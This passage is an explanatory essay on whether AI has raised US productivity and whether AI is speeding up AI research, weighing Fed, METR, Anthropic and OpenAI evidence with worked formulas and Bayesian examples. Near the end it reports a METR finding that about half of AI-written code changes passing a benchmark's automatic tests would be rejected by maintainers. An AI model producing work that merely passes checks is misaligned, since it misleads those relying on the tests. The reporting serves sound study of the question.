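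Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached a similar conclusion from the evidence available in mid-2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has so far had only a small effect on national productivity, and that the pickup in productivity growth mostly predates it. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, but the economists think large and lasting gains are likely. So do Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), who see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and a new method of invention. Byrne had earlier found that the slowdown after 2004 was real.

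Older kinds of AI could have contributed before 2022. Daniel Rock, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors on the J-curve, believes that today's statistics reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up in them, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by a business partner of both men. That would fit the timing, but the explanation needs evidence that companies using machine learning account for the gains, and Rock's remark doesn't include any.

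Syverson compared sectors of the economy, much as Stiroh had done for the late 1990s. He measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth had changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared this with the share of its businesses using AI, weighted by employment. Sectors that used more AI had improved more on average, but the relationship was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. The main exception was retail trade, where productivity growth had accelerated with little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as strong, though Syverson warned against excluding a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern.

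This is weaker evidence than Stiroh's. Syverson had only broad sectors to compare. He also measured AI use in 2025, after productivity had accelerated, so sectors that were already doing well might have had more money to spend on AI.

### Furman, Mihov and Frey

Furman is among the more hopeful economists, but mainly about the future. In July 2026 he told Feng that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. By his figures, productivity had grown 2.1% a year over that time. If it had grown 1.5% a year instead, output per hour would now be about 4% lower, so AI would explain roughly an eighth of that difference. Furman expects productivity to grow about 2.5% a year from now on, and dismisses Silicon Valley talk of 10%.

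He divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have so far gained little. Most have hardly begun. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a great deal. He expects the others to catch up, even if AI models stop improving.

Mihov, who had found no AI effect in multifactor productivity in 2024 and 2025, told Feng that his calculation for 2026 showed a decline, meaning that the same equipment and workers were producing less. This counts against the view that AI is already making the whole economy more efficient. But productivity could also decline while companies install expensive equipment that they do not yet fully use, and Mihov spoke before the strong third-quarter figures came out.

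Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) makes a more lasting objection in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. He argues that people must spend much of the time AI saves them checking its output. If a report takes an hour to write, and AI drafts it in five minutes but an expert needs 40 minutes to check it, AI saves 15 minutes. With spreadsheets, by contrast, nobody had to check the arithmetic.

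Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and newer ones can do far longer tasks, so that result is weak evidence about programming now. The need to check AI's work may still limit the gains in law or medicine, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

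Frey also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of changes in how intensively workers and machines are used, and that grew only 0.2% over the year to late 2025. He describes it as labour productivity, but the figures come from the bank's page on total factor productivity, which usually grows more slowly than labour productivity. The contrast with the official labour productivity figures is therefore less striking than he suggests.

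### What executives report

Four institutions, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the Bank of England, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. The survey took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of businesses used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Yicai's article on the survey reports that more than 80% of the executives had seen no measurable effect from AI on employment or productivity at their company in the previous three years.

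The executives who used AI may not have used it enough to notice much effect. On average they spent 1.5 hours a week with it, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI made them 14% more productive during those hours, as it did the customer support staff, their total output would rise by about 0.5%, which few managers could detect.

National productivity could also rise even if most companies see no change. If a tenth of companies, of average size, became 10% more productive over three years, they would add about a third of a percentage point a year to national productivity growth. The survey is good evidence against large gains across most businesses by the end of 2025, but it can't rule out large gains at a few.

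American executives gave more positive answers in another survey, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. The executives attributed the gains mostly to new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. Some of the difference may be real improvement that the figures missed, because better products are harder to measure than lower costs, and some may be the executives' enthusiasm.

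### Brynjolfsson's case that the gains have arrived

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that productivity gains from AI were finally visible. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thought companies were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", and had found a small group that used AI agents to finish weeks of work in hours.

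He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a lasting change. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation, and said a delayed payoff might not come. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, noted that spending on data centres could explain the growth in output. The first official figures were also weaker than the 3.7% estimate had implied. Frey reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of only 1.8% in the fourth quarter.

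Later data supported Brynjolfsson's case. On 8 December 2026 BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the fastest in six years. Output had grown strongly while hours worked had not changed. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, noted that this could explain why companies were hiring so few people. But quarterly figures swing widely, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%, revised from the 2.1% BLS first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

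Corporations outside finance had stronger figures, with output per hour up 5.0% over the year and profit per unit of output up 18.7%. Greenspan had relied on corporate profits in a similar way. This time profits may partly reflect scarcity, since Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other supplies. In manufacturing, output per hour fell 0.1%.

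None of these figures separates the effect of AI from that of other causes. Brynjolfsson's case that growth has sped up is now fairly good, but his evidence that AI caused it is mostly timing and examples of unusually successful users. He also has a financial interest in AI, because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt it.

### One formula, two forecasts

Economists disagree even more about the next ten years. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise multifactor productivity by 0.66% over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that they used the same formula:

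productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share

Labour's share is there because the saving applies to labour costs, which are only part of total costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, % of national output | 20 | 60 |
| Share of those worth automating, % | 23 | 50 |
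| Average cost saving, % | 27 | 40 |
| Labour's share, % | 53.5 | 57 |
| Gain over ten years, % | 0.66 | 6.8 |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The tenfold difference comes from three inputs combined. Replacing Acemoglu's 20% with Aghion and Bunel's 60% raises his forecast to about 2.0%. Also using their figure for the share worth automating raises it to 4.3%, and using their cost saving as well raises it to 6.4%. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, moderately more hopeful guesses for all three produce a very different forecast.

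Better evidence could narrow the gap. The share of tasks worth automating depends on the cost of AI, which is falling fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods make models about three times as efficient each year, so a share that was reasonable in 2024 could soon be too low. The average saving could rise or fall. Early studies mostly looked at tasks that were easy to check. Checking may take longer on other tasks, but newer models can also do more of the work.

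In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55% over the decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* by Fortune's business editor, Lichtenberg (2026). That lower figure matches an estimate in which Acemoglu took into account that later uses of AI would be harder than the early ones.

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) used a similar formula for three scenarios that run to 2030. The gain over six years is 0.7% in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. The formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and can reflect faster research only through its inputs. Princeton's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a set of slides by the economist Nicholas Bloom, contrasts a future in which AI's improvements lead to further improvements with one in which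 the tasks it can't do limit overall progress. Bloom notes that the two would be hard to tell apart for many years.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added a gain from AI to its productivity forecast for the first time, CSIS reports. In the 1990s, by contrast, it raised its estimate only after several years of faster growth.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on productivity growth in the 2020s, registered on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They staked $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025).

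Gordon thought 1.8% was a high target because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. He expected AI to raise productivity, but much less than trucks and aeroplanes had. He doubted that it could automate enough tasks to change the national figures much. Brynjolfsson expected AI to take less time than electricity had to raise productivity, because people can use it without special equipment or skills.

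Brynjolfsson is well ahead. After almost seven years of growth at 2.3%, productivity needs to grow only about 0.8% a year until the end of 2029 for him to win. Even if growth slowed to 1.1% now, the average for the decade would be about 1.9%. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 66% chance in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, but their forecast is undated and looks too low on these figures. Gordon could still win if there is a deep slump or a large data revision.

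The terms of the bet do not mention AI, so Brynjolfsson could win the $400 because of growth that began before ChatGPT, and Gordon could still maintain that AI had little to do with the result.

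## What is in dispute about AI speeding up AI research?

Brynjolfsson and Gordon at least agreed on which statistic would decide their bet. People who disagree about AI-accelerated research have no such statistic, and they are often arguing about different claims:

1. AI systems do much of the work in AI laboratories.
2. Researchers get more done as a result.
3. AI is improving faster than before.
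4. It is improving faster because AI systems help with the research.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. Researchers might let AI write their code but spend the time they save checking it. They might run twice as many experiments but learn little from the extra ones. AI might also improve faster only because companies bought more computing power. Yet people often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

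### How much of the work does AI do?

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Claude has also done research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

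Claude is less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude, shown how the work had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

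*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers it mentions think that agents already contribute to frontier research on their own, but pick only the low-hanging fruit, the advances that are easiest to make. If so, the share of advances that agents make overstates how much they help with the harder ones.

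Work inside AI labs also seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measured tasks by how long a human would need and looked at the length that models could complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as internal data from OpenAI showed, and 41 times as long as internal data from Google showed. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

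### Do researchers get more done?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output with AI to what they would produce without it. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

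In the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise implies a gain of more than two times for individual researchers. A similar figure follows if code contributes a third of the value of an engineer's work and engineers can partly substitute it for other things. Eight times as much code then produces twice as much value (the cube root of 8). So estimates of two, four and eight times all describe staff at one company at about the same time.

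METR also ran the early-2025 trial that randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, and in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with it. In February 2026 it published results from a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These figures probably understate the gain, because 30 to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Some ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the gain reliably.

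### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the project takes 3 + 70 = 73 days. It goes 1.37 times faster (100 ÷ 73). Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would go only 1.43 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

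overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work AI speeds up, % | Overall speed-up if that part is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 | 9.2 | 100 |

Anthropic's staff write so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck, and they have more new ideas than they can pursue. The company now also uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service.

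The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of the tasks that now take less time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have paid an engineer to spend that long on the fixes, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

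Computing power could be a tighter limit than human time. A researcher usually has to test an idea by training models, and faster coding does not provide more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, labour replaces computing power fairly easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, laboratories have to increase both together. The data therefore do not show whether a shortage of chips would hold back a large supply of automated researchers.

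### Is AI improving faster?

The strongest recent evidence for the third claim is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct next piece a 50% chance every time, its loss is 0.69 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.5), and if it gives a 60% chance, its loss falls to 0.51.

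In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), plots loss against release date and fits a line that can change slope once. By that fit, loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This amounts to a fall of about 0.12 in the nine months after February, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years or so. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

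The sevenfold figure is less certain than the acceleration itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of just under four times.

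The data are also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

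Even a perfect record of pretraining loss would leave out much of what makes models useful. After pretraining, companies train their models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Measuring loss alone would therefore miss most of the progress in those years.

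Techkoll reports that two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, did not speed up in 2026 when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster. METR's researchers hypothesize that newer models may differ in how much they gain from writing out long chains of reasoning. Both indexes let models write as much as they like, so this skill raises scores on them but does not improve pretraining loss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give a second reason for caution in METR's November review of model capabilities. They say the skills that matter for AI research are advancing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

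Anthropic's figures are less dramatic than OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different test data, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

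There is better evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It did not speed up on the fourth, perhaps because that measure allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Whether progress sped up again in 2026 depends much more on the weight one gives to pretraining loss.

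### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Anthropic believes AI already makes the company move much faster. Carollo and colleagues say AI tools appear to be directly speeding up research and development, including AI research. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's record as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Pachocki expects AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, but this forecast doesn't explain the fall in loss so far.

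On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) offers a more ordinary explanation of that fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research and used spare computing power, all within a few months. This explanation fits the timing well and implies that loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas growing help from AI should keep it falling fast.

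*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could likewise have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it may have adopted later than OpenAI did. If AI help were the main cause, one might have expected OpenAI to speed up again.

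METR has seen more of the evidence than either commenter, because it had access to confidential information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam reports that METR found Anthropic's models were accelerating AI progress. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion deserves some weight, though outsiders can't check how METR reached it.

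Growth accounting offers a way to set out what they would need to know. For a laboratory, the equation would be

growth of research output = (computing power's share × its growth) + (human labour's share × its growth) + (AI labour's share × its growth) + residual

The shares are fractions of research spending, and computing power here means the chips used for experiments, since those that run the AI workers belong under AI labour. Inputs can multiply several times in a year, so it is easier to measure growth by natural logarithms than by percentages. Here is an invented laboratory that produces four times as much useful research as it did the year before:

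| | Multiplied by | Share of spending, % | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | 3 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Human labour | 1.3 | 30 | 0.08 |
| AI labour | 10 | 20 | 0.46 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.30 |
| Research output | 4 | – | 1.39 |

AI labour accounts for a third of the growth (0.46 ÷ 1.39), and increased computing power accounts for a larger share. But this calculation counts only hours of AI work. If each hour also became three times as useful, AI labour would have grown 30-fold instead of tenfold. Its contribution would rise to 0.68, about half of the growth, and the residual would shrink to 0.08. Economists faced the same difficulty with computers until they had a quality-adjusted price index, and nobody has such an index for AI researchers.

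There is also no agreed measure of research output. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power is needed to train a model of a given ability. By one version of this measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They ask AI companies to publish how fast efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending among the inputs, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, economists could at least fill in the table above for a real company.

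AI progress was already fast when AI contributed little to the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and better use of trained models each added the equivalent of another threefold. Together these gains multiply to about 40-fold a year, and computing power accounts for roughly two fifths of that on a logarithmic scale. The paper argues that AI could greatly accelerate research in future, but these gains came largely without its help.

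Experiments can separate some causes from others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public data and each year's model design from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The gains may differ for large models. The method also doesn't show who made the improvements, so finding out how many came from AI would still require laboratories' records.

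### Could the acceleration feed itself?

People sometimes add a fifth claim, that AI will keep accelerating its own development without more people or chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this would require better AI to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their model, that happens if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out, based on what engineers have reported about their own productivity.

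By this estimate, AI can speed up research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate is rough and relies on the kind of self-report that METR has found to be too high. It is also an average over a period in which Cunningham and colleagues think the effect was growing. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) said it could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The pace of progress alone is not enough to test this claim. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration becomes visible. A productive laboratory can also make fast progress without any such amplification. OpenAI's falling loss is therefore compatible with a self-sustaining acceleration but is not a sign of one.

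### The old explanations in their new forms

Unlike productivity in Solow's day, AI progress has sped up by some measures, so the argument over its cause is closer to the one between Gordon and Stiroh after 1995. But where people see less progress than the amount of AI work would suggest, they give much the same explanations as economists gave for computers:

| Explanation | Computers | AI research |
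|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Price indexes missed better services | Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning |
| Small share | Computers were a small part of capital | Coding is only part of research |
| Delay | Companies had to reorganise | Laboratories must change how they review work and choose experiments |
| Redistribution | Companies took customers from rivals | Laboratories catch up with rivals' methods |
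| Waste | Companies bought systems they did not need | Researchers produce code and experiments of little value |

In the debate over computers, mismeasurement was mostly a reason to think that they had done more than the statistics showed. Measurements of AI's effect can be wrong in either direction, since METR's trials probably understate the gain and counting lines of code overstates it.

The small-share explanation is stronger for AI research now than it was for computers, but it may not hold for as long. Computers' contribution to growth rose gradually with their share of capital, whereas the speed-up from AI grows faster as more of the work is automated. If AI makes automated tasks ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.37 times when 30% of the work is automated, 2.2 times at 60% and 5.3 times at 90%. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against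 a large one later.

Delay is also a plausible explanation, because an idea affects a released model only after researchers have tested it and trained the model. But that takes months, whereas companies needed years to reorganise around computers, so delay can't explain missing gains for as long.

Redistribution fits less well, because a laboratory that learns a rival's method does not take it from the rival. But if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration came partly from catching up, and adding it to OpenAI's would exaggerate how much faster the whole field is moving.

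METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests and so counted as successes. In a laboratory, rejected changes like these would waste reviewers' time and add nothing to the research.

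## How long could the dispute over AI-accelerated research last?

The history of the computer paradox suggests a simple argument about AI:

1. Economists argued about computers for more than ten years.
2. They took so long because the gains came late, the data were noisy and the cause was hard to establish.
3. AI-accelerated research has the same three problems.
4. People will therefore argue about it for many years too.

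Economists argued about computers from Solow's remark in 1987 into the early 2000s. Delayed gains, noisy data and the difficulty of attributing gains to computers prolonged the argument. The small stock of computers also mattered, and productivity growth revived only when chip prices began to fall faster. Attribution is also difficult for AI-accelerated research, but its gains seem to arrive much sooner and its data come more often. Even if it shared all three problems fully, they would not necessarily take as many years to solve.

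### Where the years went

National productivity growth did not speed up until about 1995, so forecasters had nothing to detect for the first eight years. They then needed about five years to detect the change, judging by the estimates that Edge and colleagues collected. Economists took another two or three years to attribute it to computers, helped by Stiroh's comparison of industries and the strong growth that followed the 2001 recession.

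These boundaries are rough. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had evidence of gains at large companies by 1993, and Greenspan acted on his own reading of the economy in 1996. Economists also never agreed on how much of the gain came from using computers rather than making them.

The dispute over the national gains from computers lasted fifteen years, but for eight of those years the gains were still tiny. Better statistics could not have shortened that part of the dispute, which was a wait for the economy to change, though they could have shortened the rest.

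### Has the speed-up already arrived?

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

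Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main published evidence for this estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

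The evidence for the whole field is weaker, since the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

Outsiders also see different data from insiders. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that view hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well.

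The gains could arrive quickly because laboratories adopted AI quickly. Claude's share of new code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months, whereas electric motors took thirty years to go from supplying under 5% of the power for factory machinery to supplying 78%.

Some people have nevertheless applied the old explanation, that the gains are delayed, to AI. At a 2025 conference run by AI Engineer, speakers discussed METR's trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. An audience member recalled a presentation from Meta, which had measured the human effort behind each code change and found a J-shaped curve, as people lost time learning the tool before they saved any. In METR's second trial, the returning developers took less time with AI, as the J-curve would predict, and the dip had lasted about a year rather than decades. But the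 tools had also improved, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from learning.

### How quickly could data reveal a speed-up?

In the earlier Bayesian example, a person who started at 50% confidence needed about 4.4 years of productivity data to reach 90%, and a person who started at 5% needed about 10.3 years. Both needed years of data because the noise in each year's figure was as large as the change they were looking for.

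An AI indicator could be less noisy. Suppose the noise is only half the size of the change. Each observation then adds on average

(size of the change)² ÷ (2 × noise²) = 1² ÷ (2 × 0.5²) = 2

units of log-odds, four times as much as before. The person who starts at 50% reaches 90% after about 1.1 observations (2.20 ÷ 2), and the one who starts at 5% after about 2.6 (5.14 ÷ 2).

| Observations | Starts at 50% | Starts at 5% |
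|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 98% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 96% |

If such observations came every month, both people would be convinced within three months. But measuring more often does not in itself provide more evidence. Suppose instead that a whole year's progress typically strays from the trend by half the size of the change. If the monthly swings are independent, one month's progress, expressed as an annual rate, strays by √12 times as much, or about 1.7 times the size of the change. Each month then adds only about 0.17 units, so the two people need 13 and 31 months, just as long as with annual data.

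Several models may also count as only one observation. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph are versions of models that Anthropic released, because they have the same dates. If so, they are weak evidence of whether the next model will continue the trend.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic is not much larger than the roughly 1.7-fold rise in US productivity growth after 1995 that economists missed, but, more importantly, it is less noisy. On a logarithmic scale, it lies about four standard errors from no change, which adds about 8 units of log-odds (4² ÷ 2). Taken at face value, that would move even the person who started at 5% to above 99%.

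METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so it would be a mistake to take a single figure at face value. Collecting more scores won't settle which analysis is right, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Some people did change their minds quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's report led many people to expect faster progress. One was Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development. A week after METR published, he wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, since he already believed in a large speed-up. These people follow AI research closely, so others may take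 longer to change their minds.

### Data that change nobody's mind

If the two possibilities predict the same figure, observing it doesn't change the probability of either, however accurate the measurement is. In that case, one person who is 90% sure that AI caused a speed-up and another who is only 10% sure could both watch a hundred months of rapid progress without changing their estimates.

Software security shows how this can happen. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, collected public records of discoveries up to August 2026. Microsoft was publishing security flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of the 2026 entries credited AI. The encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 flaws in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, of which 18 were confirmed AI discoveries. The acceleration is clear in both cases, but the credits suggest very different roles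 for AI. Many finders may not report using it, and people may also have spent more on looking for flaws.

The disagreement over Anthropic is similar. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning. They agree on much of how the acceleration started, and differ mainly over why progress stayed fast in 2026. Continued fast progress isn't enough to show whether AI is the cause, because OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, when coding agents were still weak.

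Suppose one side expects research to progress at 2.2 times the old pace each year, the other expects 2.0 times, and the yearly measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each year's figure would shift the log-odds toward the correct side by an average of only 0.08 (0.2² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)). Someone who initially gives the correct side a 50% chance would need about 27 years of data to reach 90%, and someone who starts at 5% would need about 64.

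Other explanations are easier to test. gw attributes OpenAI's falling pretraining loss to a backlog of human research and spare computing power, and calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". A backlog runs out, so progress should eventually slow if this explanation is right. If the backlog implied 1.2 times the old pace next year and continuing help from AI implied 2.2 times, that year's figure would add 2 units.

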